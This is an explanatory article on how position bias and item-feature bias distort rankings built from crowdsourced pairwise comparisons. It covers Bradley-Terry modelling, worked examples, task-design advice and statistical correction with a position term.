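The damage depends mainly on whether the bias consistently favours the same item. If workers favour the left and every item appears on both sides equally often, the scores move closer together but mostly stay in the right order. If the worse item of a close pair is always on the left, it can end up ahead of the better one. A bias towards an item feature, such as a familiar page design, can also put the worse item ahead, whichever side it appears on, and collecting more answers doesn't correct this.

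### How often the better item wins

Suppose some workers click without looking, so that a share e of all answers goes to the left item regardless of content. The remaining answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The better item has a score d higher than the other and appears on the left in a share p of the comparisons.

The better item can win in two ways. A worker looks at both items in a share 1 − e of the comparisons, and then chooses the better one with probability f(d). In the other comparisons the worker clicks left, which picks the better item whenever it happens to be there. Together this gives

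P(better item wins) = (1 − e) f(d) + e p.

The factorBT model of Bugakova and colleagues has the same form. In their model, a worker judges the items with some probability, and otherwise responds only to irrelevant features such as position.

An analyst who ignores the bias fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. For a single pair with many answers, the estimated score difference is then the log-odds of the chance given by the formula. If one answer in five is a blind click on the left, so that e = 0.2, the analyst gets these estimates:

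| True difference | Better item always on the left | Balanced sides | Better item always on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.42 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 2.05 | 1.30 |

A negative number means that the worse item comes out ahead.

### Balanced sides shrink the gaps

With balanced sides, p is one half. If the true difference is 0.4, a worker who looks at the items chooses the better one 59.9% of the time. The formula lowers that share to 0.8 × 0.599 + 0.1, or 57.9%, and the estimate, which is the log-odds of that share, is 0.32. If the true difference is 2, the better item's share falls from 88.1% to 80.5%, and the estimate is 1.42.

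The smaller gap therefore keeps 80% of its size and the larger one 71%. Large gaps shrink proportionally more because blind clicks limit how often any item can win. However good an item is, blind clicks give one comparison in ten to its rival, so its share can't exceed 90%. This limits the estimate from any single pair to 2.20 on the log-odds scale.

The two items stay in the right order, because blind clicks help both equally and the other workers' judgements decide the outcome. The same is true of a whole list if workers compare every pair equally often. The Bradley-Terry model then ranks items by their number of wins, and a better item still has a higher expected number of wins.

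When workers see only some of the pairs, uneven shrinking can change the order even though the sides are balanced. Suppose A is better than C by 4, B is better than C by 3.6, and D lies halfway between B and C. Workers compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. With e = 0.2, A's estimated lead over C shrinks from 4 to 2.05. B's lead over D and D's lead over C each shrink from 1.8 to 1.30, so B's estimated lead over C is 2.61, and B ends up above A. This arrangement is extreme. With randomly chosen pairs, most items have both close and distant opponents, so the effect should be much weaker.

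Balancing the sides protects the scores even better if workers lean left only when they are unsure. We can model this lean by adding a bonus of 0.405 to the left item's log-odds of being chosen. When two items are equally good, the left one then gets 60% of the choices, as with e = 0.2. With balanced sides, the bonus reduces a true difference of 0.4 to 0.38 and one of 2 to 1.94. So two groups of workers can lean left equally often on equal items and still shrink the scores by very different amounts.

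### Fixed sides can reverse the order

If the better item is always on the right, p is 0 and the item gets no help from blind clicks. It is then expected to lose whenever its true lead is smaller than

−ln(1 − 2e).

This limit is 0.11 if 5% of answers are blind clicks on the left, 0.22 if 10% are, 0.51 if 20% are and 0.92 if 30% are. If half of all answers are blind clicks, no lead is large enough. A lead of 0.51 isn't negligible, since workers who look at a pair with that lead choose the better item 62.5% of the time.

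Sides can become fixed by accident. A program might fill in the file of left and right images for a Toloka task by going down a list of items and pairing each with all the later ones. The first item is then always on the left and the last always on the right. If the list has ten equally good items and e = 0.2, the expected ranking is the order of the list, with a gap of about 0.7 between the first and last scores. With enough answers, this gap would look like a real difference in quality.

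Biased workers do less harm to the ranking when they lean in opposite directions. If half of the blind clicks go left and half go right, the better item gets half of them whichever side it is on. Its chance of winning is (1 − e) f(d) + e/2 even if the sides are fixed, so the scores shrink but each pair keeps its order. This requires both kinds of worker to judge every pair about equally often. If each pair gets only three answers, some pairs will by chance get two or three workers who lean the same way.

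### More answers help only if the sides vary

Even when a computer assigns the sides at random for each answer, an item can by chance appear on the favored side less often than its opponent. Suppose the better item leads by only 0.1 and e = 0.2. By the formula, it is expected to lose if it is on the left less than about 40% of the time. In ten comparisons, the chance that it is on the left three times or fewer is 17%. In 100 comparisons, the chance that it is on the left fewer than 40 times is only 1.8%.

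When sides are drawn at random for each answer, the bias adds little to the ordinary randomness of such a close pair. With ten answers and no bias, the better item gets fewer than half of the votes 32% of the time. With e = 0.2, this rises to 33% if sides are drawn for each answer, and to 58% if the better item is always on the right.

The two cases move further apart as answers accumulate. For a true lead of 0.3 and e = 0.2, the better item wins a majority of the votes this often:

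| Answers | Sides drawn for each answer | Better item always on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66% | 39% |
| 101 | 89% | 21% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 0.5% |

Position bias acts as noise that averages out over more answers if the items' sides are randomised, but if the sides are fixed, more answers make the wrong result nearly certain.

It therefore matters when the computer randomly assigns the sides. If it assigns them once for each pair and shows every worker the same arrangement, the bias can still average out for an item, but only as the item appears in more pairs. An item with ten opponents has a 17% chance of being on the left in three pairs or fewer, whether each pair gets three answers or 3,000.

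Simulations that find a large benefit from more data can be misleading about uncorrected bias. In the simulations in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the accuracy of a recovered ranking depended most on the total number of comparisons and less on the number of evaluators who shared the work. But these simulations tested a method that accounts for the evaluators' biases. If an analyst does not correct for a consistent bias, extra comparisons reduce only the random error.

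### Features that stay with the item

A bias towards an item feature has no p to balance, because the feature is on whichever side the item is. Let x_i be 1 if item i has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be the feature's effect on the log-odds. The chance that i beats j is then

f((s_i + c x_i) − (s_j + c x_j)).

This is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with s_i + c x_i in place of the score. An analyst who fits the usual model will estimate that sum, and the fit will look good.

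In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove for a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model that a worse item overtakes a better one whenever its advantage from the feature is larger than the gap in quality. They also prove that the error remains however many comparisons are added. Their proof assumes randomised sides, so position bias doesn't cause the error.

Suppose that A is better than B by 0.2, but B has a familiar design that adds 0.3 to its apparent quality. B then wins 52.5% of the comparisons, whichever side it is shown on. After 100 answers, A may well still be ahead by chance. After 10,000 answers, a typical 95% confidence interval for B's share runs from about 51.5% to 53.5%, which excludes 50%, so B looks reliably better. The interval correctly estimates how often workers choose B, but it doesn't separate the effect of B's quality from the effect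 of its familiar design.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues also show the effect in practice, with AI models as judges. Each list had 30 answers to a factual question, five of them entirely correct. Some answers contained authoritative-sounding phrases that added no information. Five of the AI judges were competent but favoured these padded answers. Although they compared every pair in both orders, the ordinary ranking found on average only 50% to 80% of the five best answers, depending on the judge. Counting a majority over the two orders, a common remedy for position bias, found 61% of the best answers, the same as the ordinary ranking. People may respond less strongly to padding than these judges did, but swapping sides wouldn't correct whatever preference they had.

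A similar bias appears in the comparisons of faces that Pavlichenko and Ustalov collected from crowdworkers. Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, used the actors' dates of birth to calculate more accurate ages for many of the photographs. They then selected 4,806 photographs with equal numbers of men and women at every age, so that an accurate ranking by age would favour neither sex. Workers still tended to see women as younger than men of the same age, and three different ranking methods all placed too many men near the top, among the oldest. Comparing the total clicks on each side would not have revealed this bias, because workers chose left and right almost equally often.

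Ahnert and colleagues estimate that a man has a 62.7% chance of winning a comparison. If they calculated this figure before matching the ages, it overstates the bias, because the men in the unmatched photographs were older on average. They measured the effect on the ranking after matching, so that result doesn't have this problem.

### Closely matched faces in a real ranking

*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* gives a real example of how position bias affects a ranking. Qianqian Xu and colleagues ranked 30 faces by age from 14,011 answers, first without correction and then after correcting for the 17 people their method flagged. Thirteen faces moved, none by more than two places.

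The 30 faces form 435 pairs, and the correction changed the order of only ten of them. Judging by the true ages that the researchers give, it put nine of these pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order.

Eight of the ten pairs that changed order were near-ties, with original scores that differed by about 0.02 or less. In the researchers' model, a difference of 0.02 means that 51% of answers favour one face and 49% the other. The other two changes involved the same face, whose score rose by 0.09 with the correction. It moved above two neighbours, rightly in one case and wrongly in the other.

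If the correction had only shuffled near-ties at random, it should have been wrong about as often as right. If the ten changes were independent coin tosses, at least nine would favour the true order about 1% of the time. But several of the changes share a face, so they are not independent and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The evidence also comes from a single ranking of 30 faces.

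The effect was probably small because the flagged people's left and right biases partly cancelled out. Their published clicks add up to 1,096 on the left and 549 on the right. The excess of 547 left clicks is less than 4% of all the answers. An excess of that size can reorder faces that look almost the same age, but it hardly affects the order of faces that clearly differ in age.

Qianqian Xu and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to show position bias when two faces are close in age. This may be true, but the changes in the ranking aren't good evidence for it. Even if workers clicked left equally often whatever the age gap, the faces close in age would be the ones to change order.

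### Errors on close and distant pairs

Two judges can make the same number of errors and still produce rankings of very different quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley-Terry model. If two items' scores differ by 0.1, each item is almost equally likely to win, so a wrong answer has little effect on how well the scores fit. If the scores differ by 4, the better item should win about 55 times for every loss, so a few unexpected losses bring the fitted scores closer together.

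Brocai and Becker tested this with simulated judges. They generated human answers from the Bradley-Terry model and made every judge agree with exactly 60% of them, so the judges differed only in which answers they disagreed with. When a judge disagreed mostly on distant pairs, its ranking was much further from the true one, even though it was more accurate on close pairs. We therefore can't tell how good a ranking will be from the judge's overall rate of agreement.

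This is another reason why blind clicking is worse than a bias that appears only when the worker is unsure. With randomised sides and e = 0.2, blind clicks make the worse item win in 10% of comparisons, however obvious the right answer is. A worker who falls back on a favourite side only when unsure makes nearly all of the extra errors on close pairs, where they do less harm to the ranking. But close pairs do matter when all the items are of similar quality, a point Brocai and Becker make about leaderboards of the best AI models.

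A ranking can withstand a strong position bias when every pair appears in both orders, as an AI judge in their study shows. Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, compared school texts by how easy they were to understand. It chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of the pairs, and in almost all the others it chose whichever text came first. Yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with a ranking based on teachers' judgements, while another model that was consistent for 78% of the pairs reached only 0.69. Gemma's preference for the first text cancelled out, so its ranking was based on the pairs for which it chose the same text in both orders. If each pair had appeared in only one order, that order would have decided most of its answers.

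### Random votes and votes in one direction

The difference between noise and a consistent bias also appears on leaderboards of AI models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, covering 64 AI models, and replaced some of them with random votes. When 10% of the votes were random, one of the three models they followed rose five places, another fell five, and the third did not move.

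Random votes don't favour any model, so they should pull the scores together, as blind clicks do when sides are randomised. The changes of five places are therefore mostly luck. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, so their scores were already uncertain. Zhao, Rush and Goyal also give only one result for each share of random votes, and another random draw could have moved the models differently.

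They then simulated dishonest voters who always supported a chosen model. With 10% of such votes, each of the three models rose by at least four places. The share of bad votes was the same as before, but they now all favoured one model, just as biased votes favour an item that is always on the preferred side or has a feature that workers like. With many more votes, the rank changes from random voting should shrink, while those from one-directional voting should remain.

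How many places an item moves also depends on how close together the items' scores are. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing as few as 0.003% of the votes can change which AI models are at the top of a leaderboard. Those votes have to be specifically chosen, and removing the same number at random would rarely have this effect. But the result shows that the gap between leading models' scores can be smaller than the amount even a very slight bias could add. The paper also reports similarly fragile rankings on platforms that compare images, web designs and search results.

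### The choice of pairs

Workers usually see only a small share of the possible pairs, and how those pairs are chosen can reduce or increase the damage. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated comparisons of 8, 16 or 32 sounds and reversed between 10% and 40% of the answers at random. Their results also apply to blind clicking with randomised sides, although the simulation wasn't about position. Reversing 10% of the answers changes a chance of winning f into 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.8f + 0.1, which is the same result as for e = 0.2 with balanced sides. The simulations therefore correspond to tasks in which 20% to 80% of the answers are blind clicks.

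The number of sounds and the amount of noise had the largest effect on accuracy, but the choice of pairs also mattered. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than choosing pairs at random, and sometimes did worse. In a knockout with 32 sounds, 16 drop out after one comparison, while the two finalists get five each. One wrong answer in the first round removes a good sound from the rest of the tournament.

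Webb and Picinali's own method produced the most accurate rankings. In each round, it pairs sounds with similar current scores while making sure that the comparisons link all of the sounds. When the answers were very noisy, this and other simple sorting methods could beat a more elaborate one that calculates which comparison should be most informative. Webb and Picinali suggest that the noise makes those calculations misleading.

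This advantage may not carry over to workers who favour one side only when in doubt. Pairing similar items gives these workers more comparisons where they are likely to fall back on their favourite side. With randomised sides this only adds noise, but with fixed sides it could add more bias than random pairing would. The simulations didn't include such workers.

Ahnert and colleagues studied how to choose pairs when judges are biased against certain items. They simulated 400 people in two groups of equal size and equal average skill. The judges underrated one group, so that members of the other group won 75% of the time. Each simulation ran for 500 rounds of 40 comparisons. The researchers tested three ways of choosing people to compare: choosing at random, choosing three times as many from the underrated group, and giving people with a high current rank a better chance of being chosen again.

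Favouring high-ranked people when choosing comparisons made the ranking less accurate for the underrated group than for the other group. Members of the underrated group seldom reached the top, so they took part in fewer comparisons and their scores stayed uncertain. A bias in the early answers can therefore affect which answers the researcher collects later. The same could happen with position bias if a system keeps choosing the current leaders and an item leads early because of the side it appeared on.

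Choosing more people from the underrated group initially put more of them near the top of the ranking. With one of the ranking methods, this happened because the change pushed members of that group towards both ends of the list, without ranking them more accurately, and the effect faded as more comparisons came in.

### The ranking method

Changing the ranking method does little if the new method also ignores the bias. Ahnert and colleagues compared three such methods. David's Score subtracts each person's losses from their wins, giving more weight to wins against people who win often and to losses against people who lose often. RankCentrality follows a random path from losers to winners and ranks people by how often the path reaches them. GNNRank uses a neural network to look for people with similar records. When the researchers chose people at random, the neural network had little advantage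 over the simple David's Score, and none of the three removed the bias against the underrated group. All three use the same answers, which are what one would expect if the underrated people were less skilled.

A fourth method, adapted from the PageRank algorithm for web pages, gave each group an equal share of the total weight. In the simulations with bias, it produced more accurate rankings than the other three, although it placed slightly too many members of the underrated group at the top. It was more accurate only because the researchers had made the groups equally skilled, which no one could have learned from the comparisons alone.

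On the photographs of men and women, the same method was less accurate than the three that ignored the groups and left the moderate bias uncorrected. Ahnert and colleagues attribute this partly to the weaker bias in the real answers, which the method overcorrected. The method is also less suited to pairwise comparisons in general, since its designers meant it for links between web pages.

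## How can a comparison task be set up to limit the bias?

The simplest protection against position bias is to show every pair in both arrangements, so that a shared preference for one side helps both items equally. This doesn't recover the information lost when workers click without looking, and it doesn't reduce bias from irrelevant item features. Those problems need other measures, such as different answer buttons, a uniform look for the items, or questions that catch careless workers.

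### Assigning the sides

Always showing a pair in the same arrangement saves a little preparation but has no other advantage. The answers then can't be used to tell whether an item won because of its quality or its side.

With randomised sides, the computer randomly chooses which item goes on the left each time a worker compares a pair. This is easy to program, and nothing has to be rearranged if a worker quits halfway. However, one item may appear on the left more often than the other. If a pair gets four answers, there is a one in eight chance that the same item will be on the left all four times.

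Showing each pair equally often in both arrangements prevents position bias from favoring either item. On Toloka, the person who orders the task can list every pair twice in the uploaded file, with the items swapped the second time. With the default of three answers per row, each pair then gets six answers, three in each arrangement.

Exactly balancing the sides helps little unless the bias is strong. If one answer in five is a blind click on the left, randomised sides need only about 4% more answers than balanced sides to separate a close pair equally well. Balancing can even do harm if all the answers for one arrangement are collected before the other starts. Buchholz and Latorre found that cheating can become more common as a project goes on, so the later arrangement could get more of the cheaters' clicks. Mixing the two arrangements from the start is safer.

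### Showing both arrangements to the same worker

A researcher can also show a pair to the same worker twice, with the sides swapped. The better item is then on the left exactly once, so a worker without a side preference clicks left half the time on average, however much the items differ. Without the swap, an honest worker could look biased because the better item happened to be on the left in most of their tasks.

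When a worker sees a pair twice with the sides swapped, position bias shows up as a difference between how often they click left both times and how often they click right both times. Contradictory answers alone don't prove bias. A worker who has no side preference and chooses the better item of a close pair 60% of the time will give contradictory answers 48% of the time, split evenly between two left clicks and two right clicks. If the same worker also clicks left without looking in one task out of ten, two left clicks occur 29% of the time and two right clicks 19%.

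Asking the same person about each pair twice, with the positions swapped, halves the number of pairs or people that a budget can cover. The worker may also remember the pair. Someone who chose a photograph because it was on the left may recognise it on the right and choose it again to be consistent, so the two answers agree even though both result from the photograph's original position.

Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*. They asked 254 workers on Mechanical Turk which of two images contained more dots. One image always had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. Workers saw each comparison in both arrangements, but the dot patterns were new every time, so workers couldn't recognise a repeat. This isn't possible with photographs or texts, because the same item has to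 appear again. For these, researchers can repeat only a few pairs, leave a long gap before each repeat, and randomise which arrangement comes first.

### What balanced sides leave behind

Even with balanced sides, blind clicks make a study more expensive. If they make up a share e of all answers and each item gets half of them, the better item's lead over an even split shrinks to 1 − e times its size, while the random error of each answer hardly changes. Random error in the total share falls only with the square root of the number of answers, so separating the two items with the same confidence takes about

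1/(1 − e)²

times as many answers. This comes to 1.23 times as many for e = 0.1, 1.56 for e = 0.2 and 4 for e = 0.5. For example, if attentive workers choose the better item 55% of the time, a study needs about 780 answers for an 80% chance of a significant result. With e = 0.2, it needs about 1,220.

Giving less weight to unreliable workers can reduce the number of answers needed. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied questions with two possible answers. In one of their models, a share q of the workers always answers correctly and the rest guess. The number of answers the paper's algorithm needs per question is proportional to 1/q if each worker answers enough questions for it to learn who is reliable, and to 1/q² if each worker answers only a few. For q = 0.8, these proportions give 25% and 56% more answers than for q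 = 1.

Karger and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 28 Mechanical Turk workers, who each judged 50 times whether the left or right colour was closer to a third. The algorithm began to do better than a simple majority vote at about eight answers per question. This is a reason to give each worker dozens of comparisons instead of a handful. An upper limit is still useful, because otherwise one person can have a large influence on the ranking.

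Blunch argued in *Position Bias in Multiple-Choice Questions* (1984) that rotating the alternatives in a survey question doesn't eliminate position bias and may not reveal it. Blunch added that the bias often matters much more than sampling error.

These points also apply to comparisons of only two items. Suppose 70% of attentive workers prefer A and one answer in five is a blind click on the left. With balanced sides, A gets 76% of the answers when it is on the left and 56% when it is on the right, or 66% overall. That is four points too low, which is more than the margin of error of about three points for 1,000 answers. The gap between 76% and 56% at least shows that there is a bias. If half of the blind clicks went to the right instead, A would get 66% on both sides, and comparing the two arrangements would not reveal the blind clicks.

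A researcher who wants to know what percentage of people prefer A needs to correct the result, but one who only wants to know which of two items ranks higher does not, because A still comes out ahead. For a ranking of many items, Blunch's objection matters mainly when workers see only some of the pairs, because the gaps shrink unevenly and that can then change the order.

### A button for "cannot decide"

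A "cannot decide" button means undecided workers don't have to guess. In simulations by García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, adding it gave better estimates, from the same number of answers, of the boundaries between answers and of how quickly the perceived difference grows with the real one. However, the simulated people misreported at most 2% of their judgements, and none of them used the button to save effort.

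Jenadeleh and colleagues tested the button on real workers, who each compared dots with and without a "not sure" option. The researchers counted each "not sure" as half a correct answer and half a wrong one. The correlation between workers' accuracy and the difference in dots was 0.87 with the button and 0.83 without it, a small gain given the uncertainty in both figures. Workers also found the task slightly less mentally demanding with the button, although their overall workload scores did not differ significantly.

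A "not sure" button can also lose useful information. In the published counts, workers chose it for 10% of their answers. Without it, they gave about 600 more correct answers and 330 more wrong ones. If the button changed nothing else, workers who would have chosen "not sure" were right about 65% of the time when they had to guess. Splitting the "not sure" answers evenly between the two items ignores this and makes the items look more alike than they are.

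Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, found the same problem in 10,000 simulated experiments. A "no preference" button made the scores more precise, but splitting those answers between the items consistently made the gaps between scores too small. They recommend using only two buttons because this error outweighed the gain in precision. Their finding is compatible with that of García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, whose model treats "undecided" as a separate answer instead of splitting it. The button is therefore most useful to researchers who plan to use such a model.

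### Do workers use the button to avoid effort?

A paid worker could press "cannot decide" every time without looking at the items. The dot experiment shows little sign of this. Workers chose "not sure" in 14% of comparisons when the images differed by two dots, but in only 6% when they differed by 40. Someone who used the button only to save effort would press it equally often in both cases. These figures exclude 19 workers who had failed control questions or skipped too many tasks, so the rate of misuse may be higher among unscreened workers.

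Results for longer items are less reassuring. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, had workers on CrowdFlower compare web documents, either with or without a button for "equivalent". When they had the button, workers used it in 39% of their answers. Expert judges had sorted the documents into three grades of relevance, and in only 27% of the pairs did both documents have the same grade. Workers evidently chose "equivalent" for many pairs that the experts had graded differently. But they spent almost as long on each pair with the button (32 seconds) as without it (34 seconds), so it is unlikely that many skipped the reading.

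Agreement between workers fell from 0.50 without the button to 0.25 with it, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, possibly because people differ in how similar two documents must be before they call them equivalent. If so, the button brings back the personal thresholds that make grades unreliable.

Hui and Berberich also found that 96% of document triples were consistent without the button, but only 75% were with it. In a consistent triple, for example, if A beat B and B beat C, then A also beat C. Most of the inconsistent triples contained at least two ties, and such triples don't have to be mistakes. A and B can be too close to call, and so can B and C, even though A is noticeably better than C.

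Surveys offer further evidence, although they ask people for opinions rather than comparisons between items. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments in household surveys. People chose "no opinion" more often when they were putting in little effort and when the question came later in the survey. Leaving the option out did not make answers less reliable.

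Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, reached a more favourable conclusion with 4,810 paid online participants. When "don't know" was available, people chose it or skipped the question 15% of the time. They did so most often on the estate tax, which few people know much about, and those who did give an opinion were more confident in it. This suggests many "don't know" answers were honest. On some other issues the balance of opinion hardly changed, which would also fit people avoiding effort. Without the button, participants skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions, although they could skip any of them, so allowing people to skip does not replace a visible "don't know" button.

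Payment can discourage misuse of the "unsure" option. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) warns that workers may always choose "unsure" if it pays as much as an answer. It suggests paying less for "unsure" and the full amount for an answer that matches the crowd's. If "unsure" pays 0.7 cents and a matching answer pays 1 cent, a worker earns more on average by answering only when at least 70% confident. *Double or Nothing* (2014) instead bases pay on questions with known answers. This is fairer when people compare things by taste, because paying for agreement with the crowd penalises people with unusual preferences.

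According to *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (2018), the website All Our Ideas follows "I can't decide" with a list of reasons, such as liking both ideas or not knowing enough about them. A similar follow-up question could ask which item the worker would choose if forced to. This would preserve the information in the guess and make it slower to get through the task by clicking the button. The extra click might also discourage people who really are undecided from using the button. None of these studies tested such a question.

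### Buttons and styling

The form should not select any answer in advance, and both buttons should be equally far from where the pointer starts. To measure reading time separately, Hui and Berberich made workers click "Click here to judge" before the answer options appeared. If such a button were midway between the two answer buttons, it would also bring the pointer back to the middle before every answer, but it would add a click per pair.

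Jenadeleh and colleagues admitted only workers who had a computer with a screen of at least 1,366 by 768 pixels, so that both images fitted side by side. On a phone, the same page might place one image above the other, so the left image would become the top one. Excluding phones prevents this, but it also excludes people who have no computer.

Giving all items the same size, font and background removes some influences that showing each item equally often on each side can't correct. This makes sense when people are judging content, such as which search results are more relevant. If they are also supposed to judge appearance, it would remove something the ranking should measure. Researchers who can't make the items uniform can at least record the differences between them.

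### Control questions

The right answers to control questions should appear equally often on each side. If the right answer is always on the left, a worker who always clicks left gets a perfect score. If the computer picks the side at random for each of ten control questions, the same worker has a 17% chance of getting at least seven right. With five right answers on each side, this worker gets exactly five right.

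Screening workers in this way can mean discarding a lot of data. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* reports that only 615 of 1,166 batches in one experiment and 260 of 494 in the other met the requirement of 70% correct answers, so the researchers discarded almost half. Jenadeleh and colleagues removed only 7% of their workers. They had admitted only people with at least 500 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95%, which may have helped, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

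The questions also take up paid time. They made up a fifth of all comparisons in the dot experiment, but less than a tenth in the study of compressed images. Using too few makes it hard to tell a careless worker from someone who made one mistake.

### A plan for a small study

Suppose a researcher wants to rank 12 photographs by sharpness. The photographs form 66 pairs, few enough for workers to compare all of them. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise leaving out pairs with an obvious winner, because these add little to the scores. This saves a lot of money for a long list, but here the obvious pairs are worth keeping because they help to distinguish workers who click without looking from those who guess only when unsure.

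Each pair gets 20 answers, ten in each arrangement, for a total of 1,320. In the simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, errors could be very large with fewer than 20 people. If the photographs are similar in sharpness and attentive workers choose the sharper of two 62% of the time, this plan has about an 80% chance of separating those two. If the researcher expects e = 0.2, keeping the same precision takes 20 × 1.56, or about 31 answers per pair, rounded up to 32 to keep the arrangements balanced.

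The sides are assigned in groups of four workers:

1. The computer shuffles the 66 pairs, draws the sides for each, and divides the pairs into two lists of 33.
2. Two workers get one list, and two get the other. Within each list, one worker sees the drawn arrangement and the other sees every pair with the sides swapped.
3. The computer shuffles the order of the tasks separately for each worker.
4. After ten groups, or 40 workers, every pair has ten answers in each arrangement. If a worker quits or fails the control questions, a new worker gets the same list.

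Every worker also answers six control questions, with the right answer three times on each side, and must get at least five right. A worker who always picks the same side fails, but one who clicks at random passes 11% of the time. Four further tasks show two identical photographs, and seven near the end of the session repeat earlier pairs with the sides swapped. The repeats are for checking workers and are excluded from the main ranking. This makes 50 tasks per worker and 2,000 in total. At six seconds per task, the speed of the workers who compared faces, a session takes about five minutes.

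The form offers "left", "right" and "cannot decide". If a worker selects "cannot decide", the form asks which photograph they would choose if they had to. A pilot with a few workers can show whether people understand this question.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend storing the answers in a table that lists the observer, session, scene, both items and the choice. It has no separate column for the side, so a later correction for position bias is possible only if the item listed first was always on the left. For this study, each answer needs the following columns:

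| Column | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Worker's code | Estimating each worker's bias |
| Left item and right item | Separating the effect of the side from quality |
| Answer, including "cannot decide" | Modelling indecision instead of splitting it |
| Forced choice after "cannot decide" | Using the information in guesses |
| Type of task (ordinary, control, identical or repeat) | Checking workers and choosing answers for the ranking |
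| Place in the worker's sequence | Finding effects of earlier answers and tiredness |
| Times when the pair appeared and the worker answered | Finding answers too quick to be careful |
| Screen size and version of the form | Finding layout problems, such as a default answer |

A separate table should list each photograph's known features, such as size, brightness and source, because the researcher may later need them to look for biases that swapping the sides can't reveal.

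## Can a ranking model estimate the bias and remove it?

A ranking model can estimate a position bias and remove it if the items changed sides often enough during the comparisons. To remove the influence of an item feature, such as a familiar page design, the model needs information that ordinary comparisons don't contain. The correction also has to match what the workers did. For example, a model that assumes a slight preference for the left does not fit workers who click left without looking.

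### One position term for everyone

The simplest correction adds a single number b, the position term, to the Bradley-Terry model. If item i is on the left and item j is on the right, then

P(i beats j) = f(s_i − s_j + b).

Workers favour the left if b is positive and the right if it is negative. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit this model to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. They mention taste tests, where the first sample may have an advantage, and sport, where the home team may.

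Suppose workers compare A and B 200 times. A wins 71 of the 100 comparisons in which it is on the left, and 48 of the 100 in which it is on the right. The log-odds of these results are 0.895 and −0.080. The position term helps A when A is on the left and helps B when A is on the right, so

s_A − s_B + b = 0.895

s_A − s_B − b = −0.080.

Half the sum of the two equations gives A's lead over B, about 0.41, and half their difference gives b, about 0.49. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 0.29, so A is probably better and workers probably favour the left, but the size of each effect is uncertain.

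An analyst who ignored the sides would count 119 wins for A in 200 comparisons and estimate a lead of 0.38. The position term changes this very little because the sides were balanced. When they are uneven, the term can correct the estimate but makes it less precise. If A had won 71 of 100 comparisons on the left and 12 of 25 on the right, the ordinary model would estimate its lead at 0.68. The position term would lower this to 0.41, but the margin of error would grow to 0.45.

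With many items, all pairs share the same b, and maximum likelihood estimates it together with the scores. The fitted model predicts the actual number of wins for the left side, just as it predicts each item's actual number of wins. Sharing b makes it much easier to estimate. The 1,320 answers in the plan for ranking 12 photographs would give b to within about 0.11 if the photographs were similar in sharpness.

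Standard software can fit the model. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to the BradleyTerry2 software package, shows this with results from seven baseball teams. Playing at home adds 0.30 to a team's log-odds of winning, which multiplies its odds by 1.35. Including the home advantage changes the teams' scores, measured relative to the weakest team, by at most 0.04, and the order of the teams stays the same. Home games were spread fairly evenly (Milwaukee, for example, hosted every opponent six or seven times), so there was little to correct.

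### Arrangements that hide the bias

Suppose a company compares several new systems with several older ones and always puts the new system on the left. If the new system wins 71% of the time, its lead plus b must be 0.90. The lead could be 0.41 and b 0.49, as before, but the lead could also be 0.90 with no position bias, or 0 with a b of 0.90. All three explanations predict the same answers, so collecting more comparisons in this arrangement cannot distinguish them.

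The software may still print an answer when the data can't separate position bias from a real difference between the new and old systems. Many analysts, including Chen and colleagues, add an imaginary item to keep the scores finite. This pulls all the scores slightly towards each other, but it doesn't pull b towards zero. Because of the imaginary item, and not the workers' answers, the fitted model then attributes the new systems' whole average lead to position bias and rates them no better on average than the old ones.

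The same problem can arise even when items appear on both sides. Suppose a company compares each new version of a product with the previous one and always puts the newer one on the left. Every version except the first and last then appears on both sides. But if b is 0.49 and all the versions are equally good, each version seems to improve on the previous one by 0.49, and the tenth seems better than the first by 4.4. Real progress of 0.49 per version with no bias would produce the same answers.

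Comparing some versions with older ones would make it possible to estimate the position term, b, even if no pair ever changes sides. Suppose A is always to the left of B and C, and B is always to the left of C. If A leads B by 0.4, B leads C by 0.4 and b is 0.5, the log-odds are 0.9 for A and B, 0.9 for B and C, and 1.3 for A and C. The sum of the first two includes b twice and the third includes it once, so subtracting the third from the sum leaves b, which is 0.5.

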